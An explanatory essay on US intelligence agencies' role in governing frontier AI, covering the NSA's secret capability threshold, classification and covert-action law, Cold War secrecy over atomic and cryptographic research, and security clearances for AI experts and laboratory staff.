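# Intelligence agencies as governors of frontier AI: secrecy, oversight and accountability

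## What it means for intelligence agencies to govern AI

In the United States, intelligence agencies now help govern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. As of December 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the agency for code-breaking, electronic spying and the protection of government systems, decides which models exceed a secret threshold of hacking ability. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the director this power. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), thought it notable that an intelligence agency has this power rather than a civilian regulator. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, who oversees the country's spy agencies, also leads the president's task force on AI, according to ABC News' *Trump names national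 intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

There is a practical reason for choosing the NSA. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) wrote that no other federal agency has the skills and staff to probe the strongest models for dangers. He also reported, without naming his sources, that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes slows them down. The NSA denies that it is slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). Outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

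### Finding out and interfering

Intelligence agencies find out for a government what others want to hide from it. Their officers recruit informants, intercept communications and take satellite photographs. Analysts then interpret the material. When the answer is uncertain, they write an estimate, which is a formal judgment on a question such as how close a rival is to having a new weapon. The US intelligence community has 18 members across two independent agencies and six government departments, according to *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, a guide for members of Congress (DeVine, 2022).

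Most of this is espionage, which aims to learn something, while covert action aims to change something. US law defines covert action as activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad where the government intends to keep its role hidden. The definition excludes traditional military and diplomatic activities, ordinary law enforcement, and activities whose main purpose is to acquire intelligence. An agency that reads a foreign AI laboratory's email is spying. If it corrupts the laboratory's training data so that the next model fails, while hiding its role, that is covert action unless the operation counts as a traditional military activity.

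Espionage and covert action can look much alike, since an intruder who can read a server can often damage it too, but DeVine explains that their legal requirements differ considerably. Covert action requires a finding, which is the president's written decision that the operation is necessary, and the intelligence committees of Congress must generally hear of it beforehand. Espionage requires no finding, although Congress may still have a right to hear about it.

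### How the government keeps a secret

Classification is the formal act of making information secret. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), an order signed by President Barack Obama, sets the rules. An authorised official may classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it and it falls into one of eight categories. These include cryptology and intelligence sources and methods, which are the people and techniques agencies use to learn things. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause. Information is Confidential if disclosure is expected to cause damage, Secret if the damage would be serious and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave.

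Under the ownership condition, a model that a company built with its own money ordinarily falls outside the order, because it is not the government's information. When the NSA tests that model, however, the test and its results belong to the government.

The order bars officials from classifying information to conceal a violation of law, spare an agency embarrassment or restrain competition. If there is significant doubt about whether to classify something, they should leave it unclassified. Each secret gets an expiry date, commonly within 10 years and at most 25, with exceptions for the identity of human sources and for key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Enforcement is the weak point, because although the order encourages challenges to classifications that seem improper, only authorised holders of the information can use the procedure. Outsiders can ask an agency to review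 a document for release, but this is harder if they don't know the document exists.

The order *Access to Classified Information* requires employees to have both a security clearance and a need to know before they see classified information. A clearance is official permission, which the government grants after vetting a person's background. A need to know means that the person's work requires the particular information, so an engineer with a Top Secret clearance for submarine work has no right to read an estimate about foreign AI. The rule limits the harm that any one traitor or careless employee can do, but it also lets the people who hold a secret largely choose who may argue with them about it.

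### Why spying stands in for inspection

No treaty gives inspectors the right to enter a rival's AI data centres. Nuclear arms control once had the same gap, because the Soviet Union objected to inspections on its territory. When the superpowers reached their first agreements in the early 1970s, they relied instead on satellites, overflight photography, seismographs and intelligence-gathering, known together as "national technical means", as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, copies that promise almost word for word from the 1972 treaty on anti-missile systems.

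Proposals for verifying AI agreements use the tools of intelligence agencies. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight such proposals. Six would use satellites to look for hidden data centres, four would use human sources or interviews, and two would use signals or cyber intelligence. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that many of the ideal technical checks do not exist yet and that physical inspection could often take their place. A government with neither technical checks nor inspections has to rely on its intelligence agencies to learn what a rival is building.

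Intelligence agencies may not be able to tell their governments much about frontier AI research. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) judges this research harder to detect than the secret weapons programmes of the past, because chips and data centres are its only ingredients with a notable physical footprint. He cites an analysis of the algorithmic advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half took less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips supply. Nobody has a reliable way to detect so few chips. Larger experiments are easier to see, and researchers need them because many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one. Agencies can also watch individual researchers, since the number able to push the frontier is small, perhaps in the tens of thousands, but this will reveal less as AI systems take over more of the research.

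An agency can use satellite images to count buildings and estimate their power supply, but the images don't show how good the algorithms inside are. To judge the algorithms, it needs an informant or an intercepted message, which is the kind of evidence it can least safely publish.

### Four powers

An intelligence agency begins to govern when other people's choices depend on its judgment and they cannot check that judgment. An agency that only supplies facts is an adviser. In AI, an agency can come to govern through four powers, none of which has to be defined in law as regulation.

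The agencies' other roles in governing AI depend most on their judgment of rival progress. A proposal to slow down American companies looks reckless if the official view is that a foreign laboratory is three months behind, but acceptable if the estimate is three years. Few people outside the agencies have enough information to say which estimate is right.

Governing AI can also mean deciding whether to sabotage a foreign project or threaten to do so. In the United States the president makes that decision, but the agencies hold a large share of the power because they supply the evidence of danger, draw up the options and carry out the one the president picks.

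Officials may influence which companies or foreign customers can use a powerful model, and they decide who has the clearance to attend meetings where that access is discussed. In *Locked Down*, Leicht sees both kinds of control moving together in Washington, as officials limit the strongest models to trusted partners and control over AI policy passes from technology entrepreneurs to intelligence agencies.

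Lastly, agencies and the officials above them decide what the public learns. They can keep a judgment secret, publish it in full, or publish its conclusion but withhold the doubts. The third option is particularly hard to contest.

There are good reasons to exercise some of these powers in secret. If the NSA published its test of hacking ability, a developer could tune a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign hackers would learn which skills worry the agency most. Publishing the evidence for an intelligence estimate can get an informant killed. Critics of the 2026 order object that secrecy leaves no way to correct mistakes. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* lists the classified benchmark as one of those gaps, and Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes Christopher Koopman, head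 of the Abundance Institute, complaining that a company can neither see nor contest the benchmark. Both sides can be right, because exposing a test and using a faulty one cause different harms.

### What accountability requires

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Mark Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as an agency, and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an auditor. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. This definition has become standard in the study of public administration. People often use the word more broadly, to mean openness or good government in general.

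Without the duty, an agency could tell its overseers whatever suited it, and without the power to ask questions, the overseers could only listen. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences because that separates being held to account from handing over information. He interprets consequences broadly, including fines, forced resignations, bad publicity and vetoes. The forum need not impose them itself. For example, an auditor who exposes waste may leave punishment to parliament.

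Transparency is not enough for accountability under this definition, because a government can publish a document that no particular body is responsible for examining. More importantly for intelligence agencies, the definition does not require the forum to meet in public. A legislative committee that meets in private can hold an agency to account if its members receive an accurate explanation, understand it well enough to question it, and can impose consequences if they find the answer unsatisfactory. Whether existing committees meet these conditions for AI is an empirical question.

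Bovens suggests judging accountability arrangements from a democratic, a constitutional and a learning perspective. Roughly, these concern whether voters and their representatives keep control, whether anyone can gather too much power, and whether officials discover their errors and improve. Secrecy does not affect these equally. A committee that meets behind closed doors may guard reasonably well against abuse but still leave voters without the information they need to hold anyone to account at an election.

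For the four powers, the definition comes down to four plain questions:

- Who decides?
- Who must be told?
- Who can stop it?
- Who finds out later?

The third goes somewhat beyond Bovens, who treats accountability mainly as answering for actions after the fact. With sabotage, that answer may come too late to be of much use.

### An invented case

Suppose that the CIA, the main US agency for gathering intelligence from human sources, receives a report from a manager at a rival country's leading AI laboratory. The report says that the country is a year from automating AI research, so that AI systems would do nearly all the work of designing better AI systems. Intercepted messages mention a freeze on hiring junior researchers, and satellite pictures show a new data centre larger than its stated purpose requires.

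The analysts have to interpret this evidence. The manager may be repeating a boast that the laboratory made to its own ministers, and the hiring freeze could just as easily reflect a shortage of money as automation. Even if the report is accurate, "a year from automation" could mean a runaway lead or a modest gain in speed, because experts disagree, as Scher notes, about how far a shortage of computing power would hold back automated research. Many of the people best placed to judge are employed by American AI companies and have neither the clearance nor, officially, the need to know. If the analysts used an AI system to sift the intercepts, they may also have trouble explaining part of their own reasoning. In a lecture reported by Carnegie Mellon University, the law professor Ashley Deeks calls this combination a "double black box", meaning an AI system that is hard to see into, inside a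 government process that is closed to view. The estimate goes to the president as "likely, with moderate confidence", without anyone having had to approve it.

The president asks for options. One is to use the NSA's existing access to the laboratory's computers to quietly spoil its training runs. The president decides by signing a finding, and a small number of legislators are told because the law entitles them to notice, but they have no vote. Another option is to threaten sabotage unless the project stops. The rival's leaders have to hear the threat, but it can still be kept secret from the American public. In either case, the legislators see the estimate that the agencies wrote and have few independent experts to help them check it.

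Officials ask American companies to limit access to their strongest models to a few trusted customers, in case a rival copies them. The companies hear the request and perhaps the conclusion behind it, but they do not see the evidence. A company could refuse, since the request has no legal force, but its managers would not know whether the danger was real, and they have government contracts to protect.

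The hardest decision to get right is whether to tell the public. If officials announced the claim, outside researchers could check it against the rival's published work, but the rival's security service might start looking for the manager. Keeping the claim secret would protect the manager, but Congress would then debate AI laws without knowing the fact that most influences the president. Officials could also release the phrase "a year away" and withhold "moderate confidence", which would win support for whatever they already planned to do.

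Suppose the president chooses sabotage, and a year later the rival has not automated its research. The officials who favoured the operation conclude that it worked, but the outcome would have been the same if the manager had exaggerated and there had been nothing to stop. To find out which happened, someone would have to compare the original estimate with the state of the laboratory before the attack. The records needed for that comparison may stay secret for 25 years, or longer if they would identify the manager.

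## Atomic research and cryptography under secret control, 1946 to 1981

Long before frontier AI, the US government tried to control two whole fields of research through secrecy. A law automatically made new knowledge about atomic energy secret, but no such law covered cryptography, the study of codes and ciphers, so the NSA relied on patent rules, export rules and requests.

### Knowledge that was born secret

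Physicists began the secrecy themselves in April 1940, when American scientists agreed to stop publishing work on nuclear fission that might help Germany build a bomb. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the Soviet physicist G. N. Flyorov looked through foreign journals early in 1942 and saw that the leading names in the field no longer appeared. Their absence prompted him to write to Stalin, urging him to start on a bomb.

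After the war, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a bill that favoured the free circulation of basic science and restricted only some technical information. In early 1946, news broke of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada. McMahon's committee changed the title of one section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information" and gave up trying to separate science from technology. *Liminal 1946* (2013), a history of that year's atomic politics, describes an American plan to control the bomb by physically controlling materials instead of relying on secrecy.

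The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, unless the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission decided that publication was safe. Officials normally have to classify information to make it secret, but Restricted Data was secret by default, so people came to call it "born secret" or "born classified". Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes the 1946 Act and its 1954 successor as the only US statutes to set up a programme for restricting information.

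Anyone who wanted access to Restricted Data had to pass a background investigation. The commission could also take access away, as it did in 1954 from J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime bomb laboratory. The 1954 Act let private companies see some reactor data if they accepted the commission's security rules. Under the same Act, anyone who disclosed Restricted Data in order to injure the United States could face life imprisonment or death.

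Scientists and lawyers complained that the rule held back research with no military use. Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, told Congress in 1957 that nobody outside the commission's declassification office knew for certain what was public, so researchers dared to publish only old material. An expert panel had already proposed limiting born secrecy to weapons. The commission objected that the military would then decide which reactor research stayed secret.

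The ordinary classification system did not cover people who had no government money and no access to government secrets, and it was never clear whether the law did. In 1947 the attorney general thought Congress had probably meant to include them, but suggested amending the Act to remove doubt. Congress did not amend it. The problem became urgent in 1960, when companies took an interest in gas centrifuges, machines that could produce uranium for bombs in small, easily hidden plants. The commission drafted a rule for privately generated secrets and revised it for years while lawyers questioned its legal basis, but never issued it.

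### The Progressive case

In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article, based on his own research, that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. He wrote it for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine. When the Department of Energy received a copy to check for technical accuracy, its reviewers decided that parts of it were Restricted Data. Officials offered to let the magazine publish if it cut and rewrote those parts. The editors refused, and the government sued.

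In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the federal judge Robert Warren barred publication of the disputed passages of an article about the hydrogen bomb, in what he believed was the first order of its kind in US history. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and many skilled people. But he found concepts in it that he could not find in public sources, and he thought they might help a medium-sized country avoid failed approaches. He saw a "disparity of risk" between the two possible mistakes, because a country might not recover from a nuclear war as it could from a wrongly censored article.

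This reasoning gives the government a large advantage. It depends much more on how bad each outcome would be than on how likely it is, so officials can win by describing a big enough disaster. Warren also had little independent help in judging the likelihood. He considered appointing his own panel of experts but decided that they would only add to the opinions already before him. The magazine later asked him to lift the order because the article's three key concepts were already public, according to a second ruling also titled *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, 1979), but the order stayed in force.

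In August 1979 Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, sent newspapers and members of Congress a letter containing much the same information. The government obtained a court order against a student-oriented newspaper in Berkeley on 15 September, but a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter the next day. The government dropped the case on 17 September, before the appeal court had ruled, so no higher court decided whether the born-secret rule was constitutional when applied to a private writer. The Department of Energy still counted the case as a success, because two courts had enforced the Act. *The Progressive* had to pay about $250,000 in legal costs.

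The case gave other authors a reason to avoid voluntary review. The lawsuit began because the department had seen the article in advance, whereas the Madison newspaper printed Hansen's letter before officials could stop it.

### Warnings and secrecy orders

The NSA had most of American cryptography to itself until the 1970s, when electronic banking and computer networks created a civilian need for ciphers and university researchers took up the subject. The agency first tried to influence their funding. In April 1977 two NSA officials told the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's basic research, that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over cryptographic work. Fred Weingarten, who ran the relevant programme, replied that the foundation's lawyers had already checked and found no such directive. He agreed to send the NSA research proposals for technical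 comment but would not accept secret reviews, which he described as "Don't support this but I can't tell you why."

That July an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, warning that researchers who discussed their cryptographic work might be breaking export law. The law treated cipher equipment and technical data about it as munitions. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains that the law could apply to a talk given inside the United States, because foreigners might hear it and the speaker might therefore be exporting the data.

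The IEEE went ahead with a planned symposium. Professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would support them legally, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), and the government took no action. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard*, an unclassified summary of a secret inquiry, found that the agency had not prompted the letter and that Meyer had acted alone. But researchers could not have known this when the letter arrived. Martin Hellman, a cryptographer at Stanford University, had asked the NSA which topics to avoid, and its staff would not tell him.

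In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the export rules were unconstitutional where they required private scientists to get approval before disclosing cryptographic ideas. The government did not publish this opinion, and researchers learned of it only after a House subcommittee put it on the public record in February 1980. The NSA's director, Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, disagreed with the opinion and cited a court decision that he thought supported the rules.

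Patent law gave the NSA a stronger tool. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, if the head of a defence agency believed that disclosing an invention would harm national security, the Patent Office could question the request for a secrecy order but had to impose it. In the 1979 fiscal year, the office received 107,409 applications and issued 243 orders. Only 43 of these covered applications that did not already carry classification markings, so the system mostly affected the government and its contractors. Private inventors who received orders had little protection. The House Committee on Government Operations found that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified.

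George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on 21 April 1978. He had invented a cipher device with a National Science Foundation grant, and a university foundation had applied for the patent. Disclosure was punishable by up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, but the order did not state what the danger was, how long the order would last or how to appeal. Davida also had to report the names of people he had sent his technical report to, although the department's secretary may have sent copies to anyone who asked. After newspapers across the country reported the story, the Patent Office cancelled the order in June. Bobby Inman, the director of the National Security Agency, later admitted that the material was already in the open literature and blamed a mid-level employee. The House committee rejected that excuse because the law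 makes the agency's head responsible.

At about the same time, the NSA obtained a secrecy order on a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios, invented by Carl Nicolai and his partners. The agency's reviewers disagreed about whether the device was dangerous, and Inman personally chose secrecy. He told the journal *Science* that in uncertain cases the agency should "err on the side of national security". President Obama's 2009 classification order requires the opposite when there is significant doubt. The Patent Office lifted Nicolai's order in October 1978, after he attacked it publicly, and the inventors received their patent in 1980.

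Both inventors got their orders lifted within six months, but they had to complain publicly first. The NSA improved its procedure afterwards. Inman required a board of senior staff to approve any new request for an order, and by 1980 the agency had only seven orders in force, six of them on inventions more than 40 years old.

### Inman's case for restraint

In October 1978, Inman gave *Science* the first press interview by any NSA director, and in January 1979 he gave a public speech. He argued that open research could hurt the agency in two ways. Foreign governments might learn that their ciphers were weak and replace them, or academics might rediscover and publish the principles behind American ciphers. He accepted that civilian cryptography was useful and did not want to stop it.

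He proposed restricting only a small core of information, under criteria as clear as secrecy allowed. The government would have had to prove its case to a judge, perhaps in a special secure court, and compensate anyone who lost money. The proposal would have given researchers far more protection than the patent law did.

Inman told a House hearing in March 1980 that the new House intelligence committee had seen documented cases in which the country lost vital information because of publication, but that he could not describe them in open session. The committee could question the agency about those cases, but the researchers who would have to obey the restrictions could not examine the evidence.

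His critics disputed the size of the benefit. Hellman argued that only developing countries still lacked secure ciphers and that they were catching up. The United States, as the most computerised country, had the most to lose if its banks and businesses used weak ciphers. Davida told the March hearing that theory and application often differed little in computer science, because a programmer could quickly turn an abstract procedure into a working cipher. If Davida was right, it would be hard to keep Inman's restricted core small.

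In August 1980 the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, a leading cryptographer, that it would not fund parts of his proposal. The NSA wanted to fund those parts instead. Adleman said he would not take the agency's money because he feared that it might classify his results and cut off his funds if he objected.

### A voluntary scheme

The American Council on Education, which represents colleges and universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to look for a compromise. It first met in March 1980, and its members included Davida and the NSA's general counsel, Daniel Schwartz. Secrecy rules prevented Schwartz from proving that open cryptography could sometimes endanger national security, so he asked the others to accept this provisionally. In May the group voted 7–1 to consider a system of restraint before publication, without committing to recommend one.

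A draft from that September shows how the system might work:

- Authors and publishers would voluntarily send the NSA papers that fell within a narrow definition of sensitive information.
- The NSA would review them within strict time limits.
- If the NSA and an author disagreed, five people with security clearances would study the paper. The NSA's director would choose two, and the president's science adviser would choose three from outside government.
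- The five would advise the director on whether the government should try to block publication.

The group's final report recommended voluntary review, though Davida dissented. Denning (1981) brought the report to computer scientists in *Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group*. In *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, Landau wrote that the NSA had asked for prior review and got it, and that mathematicians had lost a freedom.

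The five-member panel was the best part of the plan, because most of its members would come from outside the government and could see the NSA's reasons. The author still could not see them, so giving way would mean trusting the panel's judgment. That is more reasonable than trusting the agency alone, but only if the panel included people who understood cryptography. Cipher Deavours, a mathematician who edited the journal *Cryptologia*, thought the study group itself lacked such people, and compared it to a group of biologists assessing physics.

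Deavours told the House subcommittee that the NSA's informal review had caused three articles to be withheld from his journal in three years. One was his own 100-page paper on how Polish mathematicians broke the German Enigma machine before the Second World War. He had sent it to the NSA voluntarily and asked for a reply in about two weeks. About three months later, someone called and asked him not to publish because "it would hurt us". Deavours was willing to cooperate, but he wanted "a decent reason". The House committee warned the NSA that it would exhaust the goodwill of such authors if it kept treating every paper as a threat. Goodwill also matters in the 2026 request for a pause in encryption research.

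### Was the secret reviewer trustworthy?

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) is a rare case in which the NSA's secret advice can be checked against later evidence. The National Bureau of Standards wanted a cipher that government offices and businesses could use for unclassified data. It asked the NSA to help evaluate candidates and published a call for them in May 1973, according to *Data Encryption Standard*, a history by NIST, the bureau's successor. None of the first entries was good enough. After a second call in 1974, IBM submitted the design that became the standard in 1977.

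DES scrambles data using small substitution tables called S-boxes. IBM did not explain how it had chosen them. Walter Tuchman of IBM said that the company had inadvertently used classified design principles and that the NSA had asked it not to reveal them. Outsiders suspected that the tables contained a hidden weakness that only the NSA could exploit.

They turned out to be wrong. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker obtains encryptions of many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then looks for patterns in how the encrypted versions differ. In a badly designed cipher, these patterns reveal the key. DES resisted the attack unusually well. Coppersmith explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that IBM's team had built in defences from the start, so that an attacker would need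 more than 10<sup>15</sup> bytes of chosen text. IBM had known of the attack since 1974 and had kept it secret at the NSA's request. The NSA's contribution to these defences is uncertain, because the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found only that the agency had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes.

But the same committee found that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient. A DES key has 56 bits, which allows 2<sup>56</sup>, or about 72 quadrillion, possible keys. Every bit removed halves the work for an attacker who tries them all, however good the S-boxes are. The NSA had an obvious motive for wanting a cipher that most attackers could not break but its own computers might, although the committee did not find that this was its reason. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine that found a DES key in less than three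 days.

In 1977 outsiders had no good way to tell the NSA's sound advice from its bad advice. Anyone who trusted the agency completely accepted a key that was too short, but suspicions that it had sabotaged the S-boxes were wrong. The Senate committee, which could see secret evidence, correctly reported in 1978 that the NSA had not tampered with the design. On the key, it recommended only that the standards bureau watch for computing advances that might make DES less secure.

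## Security clearances and who may take part, 1954 to 2026

All five reviewers in the 1980 cryptography plan would have needed security clearances. Only the government can grant these, so it would have had some say over who could question its judgment. The same applies to any classified discussion of frontier AI.

### Getting and losing a clearance

People can apply for a clearance only if a government agency or a government contractor sponsors them for a job that requires one. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. Investigators check the answers and interview people who know the applicant, and officials weigh the results against 13 guidelines. They grant the clearance only if doing so is clearly consistent with national security, so doubts count against the applicant.

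An agency can suspend a clearance at once while it looks into a concern. To revoke one, it normally has to explain its reasons in writing, let the holder reply with a lawyer's help and offer an appeal to a panel of senior officials. The agency's head can withhold any of these steps by certifying that the step would reveal classified information and damage national security.

The number of clearances peaked at 5.1 million in 2013, the Federation of American Scientists reported in *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink* (2016). In fiscal year 2019, 4.2 million people were eligible to see classified information, but only 2.9 million had active access, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Many People Have a Security Clearance?* (2021).

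The two numbers differ because of the need-to-know rule. Agencies also keep their most sensitive intelligence in compartments, each with its own list of approved readers. An AI adviser with a Top Secret clearance could therefore spend years in government without seeing the estimate of Chinese progress that a policy depends on.

### The Oppenheimer hearing

After the Second World War, J. Robert Oppenheimer chaired the General Advisory Committee, scientists with security clearances who advised the Atomic Energy Commission. In October 1949 all eight members present advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. President Harry Truman overruled them. Oppenheimer remained an influential adviser, but he made enemies in the Air Force and at the commission.

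In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Most of his evidence was old. Officials had known for years about Oppenheimer's Communist friends and relatives and had cleared him anyway. President Dwight Eisenhower nevertheless ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and all secrets. Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, offered Oppenheimer the chance to resign, but Oppenheimer asked for a hearing.

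The hearing lasted about four weeks in April and May 1954. Oppenheimer's lawyer had no clearance and had to leave the room when certain secrets came up. The commission's lawyer could surprise witnesses with documents the defence had never seen. The FBI also listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passed information to Strauss.

The three-member board concluded that Oppenheimer was loyal and unusually discreet, but voted 2–1 against him, partly because it found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "disturbing". The commission upheld the result 4–1 on 29 June, but cited his character and associations and denied that his opinions had counted. His consulting contract was about to expire, so the commission could have ended his access by letting it lapse.

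Oppenheimer's 1954 security hearing removed an informed critic from later arguments over nuclear policy, and other scientists saw that they might be punished for dissent. It did not settle the argument over the hydrogen bomb, which he had lost while he still had his clearance. Oppenheimer died in 1967. In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision because the Atomic Energy Commission had broken its own rules, but she did not reconsider whether he should have had a clearance.

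### What courts will review

*Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) concerned a man who lost his job at a naval facility because the Navy denied him a clearance over his criminal record. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints about dismissal. The Supreme Court ruled that the board could not examine the Navy's reasons for denying the clearance, because "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance" and outsiders without expertise cannot reasonably second-guess a prediction about whether someone will betray secrets. The board could still check that the job required a clearance and that the Navy had followed the proper procedure.

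Federal judges in Washington have since distinguished between the government's clearance decisions and how it makes them, as the US District Court for the District of Columbia explained in *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025). They have heard a complaint about intrusive questions and a claim that an employee knowingly gave investigators false information. But in *Lee* (2024), the appeals court refused to hear even constitutional challenges to an individual clearance decision, "at least absent congressional action" to limit the government's discretion.

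In March 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of people including Joe Biden, Hillary Clinton, Kamala Harris and Letitia James, New York's attorney general, according to the ACLU of DC's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). The order also covered Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had represented the whistleblower behind Trump's first impeachment. In August the administration said it was revoking the clearances of 37 current and former national security officials, according to PBS News's *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney*. Other orders suspended clearances at law firms whose work the president disliked.

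Four judges struck down the orders against the firms Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. In December 2025 Judge Amir Ali also blocked the March order as it applied to Zaid. Ali accepted that he could not judge whether Zaid deserved a clearance. But officials had not assessed Zaid individually, and Ali found it likely that they had skipped the usual process to punish him for his clients.

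The government appealed, and in May 2026 its lawyer told the appeals court that judges cannot review a president's decision to revoke a clearance, even if the reason was race or the holder's refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, according to Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al* (2026). The Texas Lawbook reported that Paul Clement, who represented the firms, mocked the idea that the president had considered all 13 factors for every employee. Zaid's case was still open in July, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*.

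Despite these rulings, an agency that wanted to silence a cleared AI adviser could write an individual assessment citing a foreign relative or an unpaid debt. Under *Lee*, a court would probably not ask whether that was the real reason. The agency could also keep the clearance in place and stop inviting the adviser to meetings.

### Who builds American AI

The order *Access to Classified Information* normally limits clearances to US citizens. Agencies can give limited access to foreigners with special expertise, but only for compelling reasons. This rule matters more for AI than for most defence work because American AI laboratories employ so many people from abroad.

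Nobody outside the AI companies knows exactly how many foreign staff they employ, because they do not publish the figures, as Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) points out. It cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad. Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) looks at researchers at US institutions whose papers a top AI conference accepted in 2019, and reports that 31% took their first degree in the United States and 27% in China. By 2022, 38% of top AI researchers at US organisations had a first degree from a Chinese university, according to a Paulson Institute study reported in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

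All 11 researchers Meta named for its superintelligence laboratory in 2025 were immigrants, and seven came from China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). Foreigners earn a bit over 40% of US doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025) found that this share had been stable for decades.

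These figures overstate how many researchers the citizenship rule excludes, because many immigrants have become citizens. But a naturalised citizen with parents in Shanghai may struggle to get a clearance, since foreign influence is one of the 13 guidelines.

### Outside the room

A classified meeting about a rival's AI would therefore exclude many of the people who understand the technology best, as well as most congressional aides. Members of Congress need no clearance because they hold elected office, but their staff do. In 2021 the Senate agreed that each senator could have one personal aide eligible for compartmented intelligence, while personal aides in the House could hold no clearance above Top Secret. A representative briefed on compartmented intelligence about AI might have nobody in the office to discuss it with.

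Allied governments see only the American intelligence that Washington releases to them. American officials mark some of it "NOFORN", which means that no foreign nationals may read it, even if an ally's experts are testing the same models. Campaign groups and most academics cannot seek a clearance because they have no sponsor. AI companies are better placed because they have government contracts. Semafor reported that the White House had discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic a framework for evaluating models' cybersecurity risks, but did not plan to publish the details. Both companies have a commercial interest in the result, and their critics were not included in the discussion.

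Experts who are cleared give up some of their freedom to speak. Before seeing compartmented intelligence, they sign a lifelong agreement to submit for government review any writing that might draw on it. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without this review. The government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information, but in 1980 the Supreme Court made him hand over his earnings from it.

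An AI researcher who signed a secrecy agreement might have to show that an idea came from public work and not from a classified briefing, which could be hard if the two overlapped. Many would prefer not to sign, and the public would then hear mainly from experts who had not seen the classified evidence.

### Vetting laboratory staff

There is a good case for vetting people with access to the most valuable secrets, such as model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to develop it and could also remove its safeguards. In July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

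Insiders have already stolen AI secrets. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied more than 1,000 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese start-ups. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

Vetting does not catch everyone. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb, had passed British security checks before he joined Oppenheimer's wartime laboratory. Foreign origin is also a weak predictor of who will leave. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still at US institutions and ten had moved to Chinese ones, including Yang Zhilin, who founded the AI company Moonshot. Broad suspicion could drive away some who would have stayed. According to The Star, Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher, wrote that he had left Anthropic for Google partly because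 he objected to statements by Anthropic's executives about China.

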